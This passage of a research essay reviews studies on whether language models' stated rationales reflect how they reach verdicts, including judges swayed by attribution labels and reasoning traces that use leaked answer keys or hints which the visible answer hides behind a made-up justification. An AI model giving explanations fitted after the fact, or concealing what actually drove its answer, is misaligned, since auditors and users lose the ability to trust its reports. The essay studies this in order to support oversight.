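In Jin and Chen's code reviews, GPT-4o rejected 88% of the programs when half of them were correct, so at least 38% of its verdicts were wrong. Rationales independent of the verdicts would have contradicted them in at least 38% of outputs, however accurate the rationales were. The estimated rate was about 2%, so the rationales were clearly not independent. GPT-4o may have fitted them to the verdicts, or it may have misread the requirement and based both the verdict and the rationale on that misreading.

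Even knowing whether the rationale or the verdict was right in every case may not be enough to distinguish the three views, because each can explain the counts for the 87 patients under Zhang and colleagues' fifth impairment prompt.

| Account | Only the verdict wrong | Only the rationale wrong | Both wrong | Neither wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 9 | 1 | 9 | 68 |
| Separate judgments: 20 hard patients, on whom the verdict is wrong 90% of the time and the rationale 50% | 9 | 1 | 9 | 68 |
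| Slips: the underlying decision is wrong for 10 patients, and the model reverses 11.5% of labels | 8.9 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 68.1 |
| Fitted rationales: 49% copy the verdict, and 3% of the rest are wrong | 9 | 1 | 9 | 68 |

The exact matches are weak evidence, because an account with three adjustable numbers can reproduce almost any table of this size. The slip account has only two, but it doesn't easily explain why all ten contradictions had "Yes" labels. Random slips would have produced "No" labels about a third of the time, so the slips would have to be biased towards "Yes".

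### Changing one half to see whether the other follows

A better test is to interfere with the output. For a verdict-first output, an experimenter can write the label by hand and let the model continue. Doing this twice for each applicant, once with "accept" and once with "reject", gives a direct estimate of copying:

c = P(rationale favours "accept" | forced "accept") − P(rationale favours "accept" | forced "reject").

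If the model argues for acceptance in 90% of cases after a forced "accept" and in 30% after a forced "reject", then c, the difference between the two rates, is 0.6. Rationales that depend only on the applicant contribute equally to both rates and cancel out, so the experimenter does not need to know which applicants deserve an interview.

When a model writes its reasoning before its label, an experimenter can replace the reasoning and see whether the label changes. The extreme form of each view implies a different pair of results.

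| Intervention | Separate judgments | One decision with slips | Fitted rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force the opposite label, then ask for the rationale | Rationale stays the same | Rationale stays the same | Rationale changes sides |
| Replace the reasoning, then ask for the label | Label stays the same | Label follows the new reasoning | Label stays the same |

None of the 2026 studies discussed below forces opposite labels on a classifier, but each changes something related.

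Earlier work looked instead for an association between labels and rationales. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith studied T5 models trained to give a label and a free-text rationale together, on commonsense questions and pairs of sentences. One test added noise to the input and checked whether labels and rationales deteriorated at similar noise levels. The other checked whether the parts of the input that mattered for the label also mattered for the rationale. The models did well enough on both tests that the researchers saw potential for faithful explanations.

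These tests rule out a rationale unrelated to the case, but the label and the rationale could still come from separate judgments. Two doctors reading the same smudged chart independently would also both make more mistakes and rely on the same entries. The tasks are close to ordinary classification, but these models learned to explain from human-written rationales for the same tasks, whereas people usually ask for explanations from a general-purpose model without that training.

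### Replacing reasoning after the answer has settled

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for the moment when a model settles on its answer. They tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of reasoning problems. They split each written solution into steps and, at each step, converted the model's internal state into probabilities over its vocabulary. They counted the model as committed to the correct answer if that answer had a probability above 0.3, then checked whether the text had stated it yet.

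The internal signal matched the text on only 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the text continued while the signal hardly moved. Removing the answer's direction from the internal state changed whether the final answer was right in up to 55% of cases for one model, so the signal seems to affect the answer. The 55% figure comes from a small sample and from the intervention strength that had the largest effect.

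For the replacement test, Li and colleagues overwrote the settled step in 1,733 solutions with text of the same length from another problem, then asked the model for the answer again. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Overwriting a nearby step lowered it by 2.0 points, and overwriting a random step lowered it by 2.1. The answer apparently did not depend on what the model wrote at the settled step, but it hardly depended on any other single step either.

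The average also doesn't show the large differences between tasks. Overwriting the settled step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on one set of logic problems and raised it by 9.7 points on a set about tracking objects as people swap them. Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change, if as many become right as become wrong.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues stopped the solution early and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher when they stopped at a settled step than at a random one. This comparison favours the settled steps, because they chose the one where the correct answer was most probable. Compared with stopping at a neighbouring step, the gain was 2.8 points overall, with 8 points on multiple-choice logical deduction and about zero on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

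These results count against the strongest form of the slip view, in which the written reasoning determines the label right up to the end. They are consistent with both of the other explanations, separate judgments and fitted rationales. Earlier reasoning may still matter a great deal. In the same study, writing out the reasoning tended to raise accuracy most on the tasks where text and signal agreed least, although one set of planning problems accounts for much of that pattern.

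The study also reports that 15.5% of mismatches were "contradictory states", meaning confident disagreements between the internal signal and a record of whether the correct answer has appeared in the text. These are not contradictions between rationale and verdict. A solution that hasn't reached its conclusion yet can count as a contradictory state.

Some of the findings probably apply to classification, since a model can often guess a label early and the effect was clearest on tasks with a few fixed options. A judge might settle on a grade after the first criterion and keep it even if the rest of its comment describes a serious fault. But Li and colleagues inserted unrelated text, not an argument for another answer, and a model that ignores unrelated text might still change its verdict after reading three reasons against it. The measure also tracks only the correct answer, so it cannot show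 when a model settled on a wrong one, which an auditor of contradictions would most like to know.

### Misleading labels and the judges' explanations

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five open judge models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model compared two summaries of a document and returned a preference or a tie, followed by a short explanation. In most of the experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so neither was better in content. The researchers varied only the information attached to the summaries. They showed no labels, labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to an older summarizing program, the same labels swapped, or an uninformative badge.

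The judges first decided with the swapped labels in view, and then the researchers revealed the original ones. With a plain prompt, the judges changed their preference in 76% to 85% of cases. The range was similar, 76% to 82%, when the prompt told them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The summaries had not changed, so these verdicts must have depended heavily on something other than the text.

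The study's main measure of label influence is harder to interpret. It is the share of all movement in the verdicts that went towards the side the label favoured, so a single changed verdict could produce a score of 1.00. With the plain prompt, the score was 1.00 for the original labels and about 0 for the swapped ones. A judge comparing two paraphrases cannot know which labelling is the original, so a judge that simply followed labels should have followed both.

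Tapwal and colleagues also examined cases in which the verdict stayed the same after the labels were swapped. If the rationale gives the reasons for a decision, it should stay roughly the same too. They report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between the old and new explanations, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). On their definition, 0.5 means unrelated, so the explanations would be at least as close to opposite as to unrelated. That is implausible for two comments on the same pair of summaries, and the figure may come from a different calculation. The explanations probably did change, but by an unknown amount.

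They also scored whether an explanation's wording was closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other one, with 0.5 meaning that it leaned neither way. Mistral's explanations scored about 0.43, Llama's scored 0.25 to 0.35, and those of the other three models scored 0.10 or less. None of the judges' explanations therefore leaned towards the favoured label more often than not, which gives little support to the idea that the judges fitted their explanations to it.

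The remedy the researchers tested tells us more about the link between explanation and decision. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations, and then scored the summaries from those fixed notes alone. Changes after the reveal fell to between 5% and 22%. Some of that stability is built in, because the notes could not change. The judges also declared far more ties, 82% to 94% against almost none with the plain prompt, and a judge that usually calls a tie has less reason to change its verdict. Still, the result suggests that developers can make a verdict depend on written reasons by having the model compute it from them.

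This study's setting is the closest of the four to grading, but its evidence is weaker. The judge models were small, the task was comparing summaries, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The study also did not check whether any explanation contradicted its own verdict.

### What the trace admits and the answer omits

Comparing a model's reasoning trace with its visible answer can reveal reasons that the visible rationale leaves out. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. Young then took the 10,506 responses in which the model chose the wrong option that the hint suggested, and searched both the trace and the answer for words connected with the hint.

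| Where the words appeared | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |

On these figures, someone who read only the visible answers would have missed most of the influence that appeared in the traces. The share of responses that mentioned the hint only in the trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The share also varied by type of hint. Models often openly deferred to a professor, but 62.7% of the responses that followed improperly obtained information mentioned it only in the trace.

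Much of the gap comes from answers with no explanation. GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned a hint in its visible answers, which were usually just a letter. Such an answer has no visible rationale that could contradict the verdict.

A keyword search is also more likely to find a match in a long trace. The median trace was more than 4,000 tokens long, and the keyword list included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can appear without any reference to the hint. Choosing the hinted option also doesn't prove that the hint caused the choice, since a model might have made the same mistake without it.

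The examples with full visible explanations are few but more relevant. In a question about diabetic patients, the hint pointed to option D, that they are less likely to have mineral deposits block their catheters. DeepSeek-R1's trace included the point that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. Its visible answer was D, with the explanation that diabetes dilutes the urine and so reduces the minerals that cause blockages. Young found no sign of that argument in the trace. This is what we would expect under the fitted-rationale view, and an auditor comparing the visible rationale with the verdict would find no contradiction.

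How much a model discloses also depends on how long it can reason. When *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* told Qwen3-8B to solve problems within a token budget, the reasoning trace's share of the response fell from 78% to 33%. The model also became more likely to omit the cue or setting that changed its answer. A developer who shortens reasoning to save money may therefore get rationales that are less informative but no more contradictory.

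Young's multiple-choice format resembles classification, but real cases rarely contain a planted hint. The nearest equivalent for the payroll applicant would be a note in her file that the director dislikes her. The model might mention that note only in a trace that the employer never reads.

### Training a model to explain itself

If models differ in how closely their explanations follow their decisions, training may account for some of the difference. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how their own answers would change if part of the input were removed. In one of the three tasks, the model reads a Reddit post in which someone asks whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and gives a verdict. The removable part is an instruction that presents the story as the user's own or somebody else's. In the other two tasks, the removable parts are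 a hint in a multiple-choice question and the user's stated role in a request that the model might refuse.

Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted its own behaviour exactly in only 14% to 18% of cases, even with worked examples in the prompt. This fits the separate-judgments view, since the model could give a verdict but not identify what the verdict depended on. The score may also reflect confusion about the question. The Reddit task has only four possible predictions (two verdicts, changed or unchanged), so random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time.

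Guo and colleagues then trained the model on correct explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for changes in that behaviour. The behaviour still changed in some cases, so the training explanations for those cases no longer described what the model did. In those cases, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour 82% of the time on the Reddit task, 79% on the hint task and 63% on the refusal task, so it had learned more than to recite its training data. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new.

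The researchers also looked for a shared mechanism on the hint task by copying internal activations from one prompt into another and measuring how much each copy shifted the answer and how much it shifted the explanation. The two shifts were strongly correlated (0.89), compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This is experimental evidence that one computation can drive both a decision and a statement about it, a connection assumed in the slip view.

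A model can therefore acquire a close coupling between explanation and decision, and the right view of that link may differ from one model to another. The conditions for acquiring it are not fully clear. When the researchers varied the share of training explanations that agreed with the model's current behaviour, the effect appeared at about 70% agreement and vanished at 60%. However, a separate test that varied the learning rate produced evidence that agreement alone does not account for the effect.

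The result applies only partly to ordinary rationales. The trained models answered a separate question by filling in a fixed sentence about whether their verdict would change, rather than writing a free-text justification beside the verdict. A model that correctly predicts that its judgment would change under a different framing could still write a paragraph that argues for the wrong side. Guo and colleagues also trained and tested each model on a single task, so the results do not show whether a model that learned to explain its verdicts on Reddit disputes would explain its hiring decisions any better.
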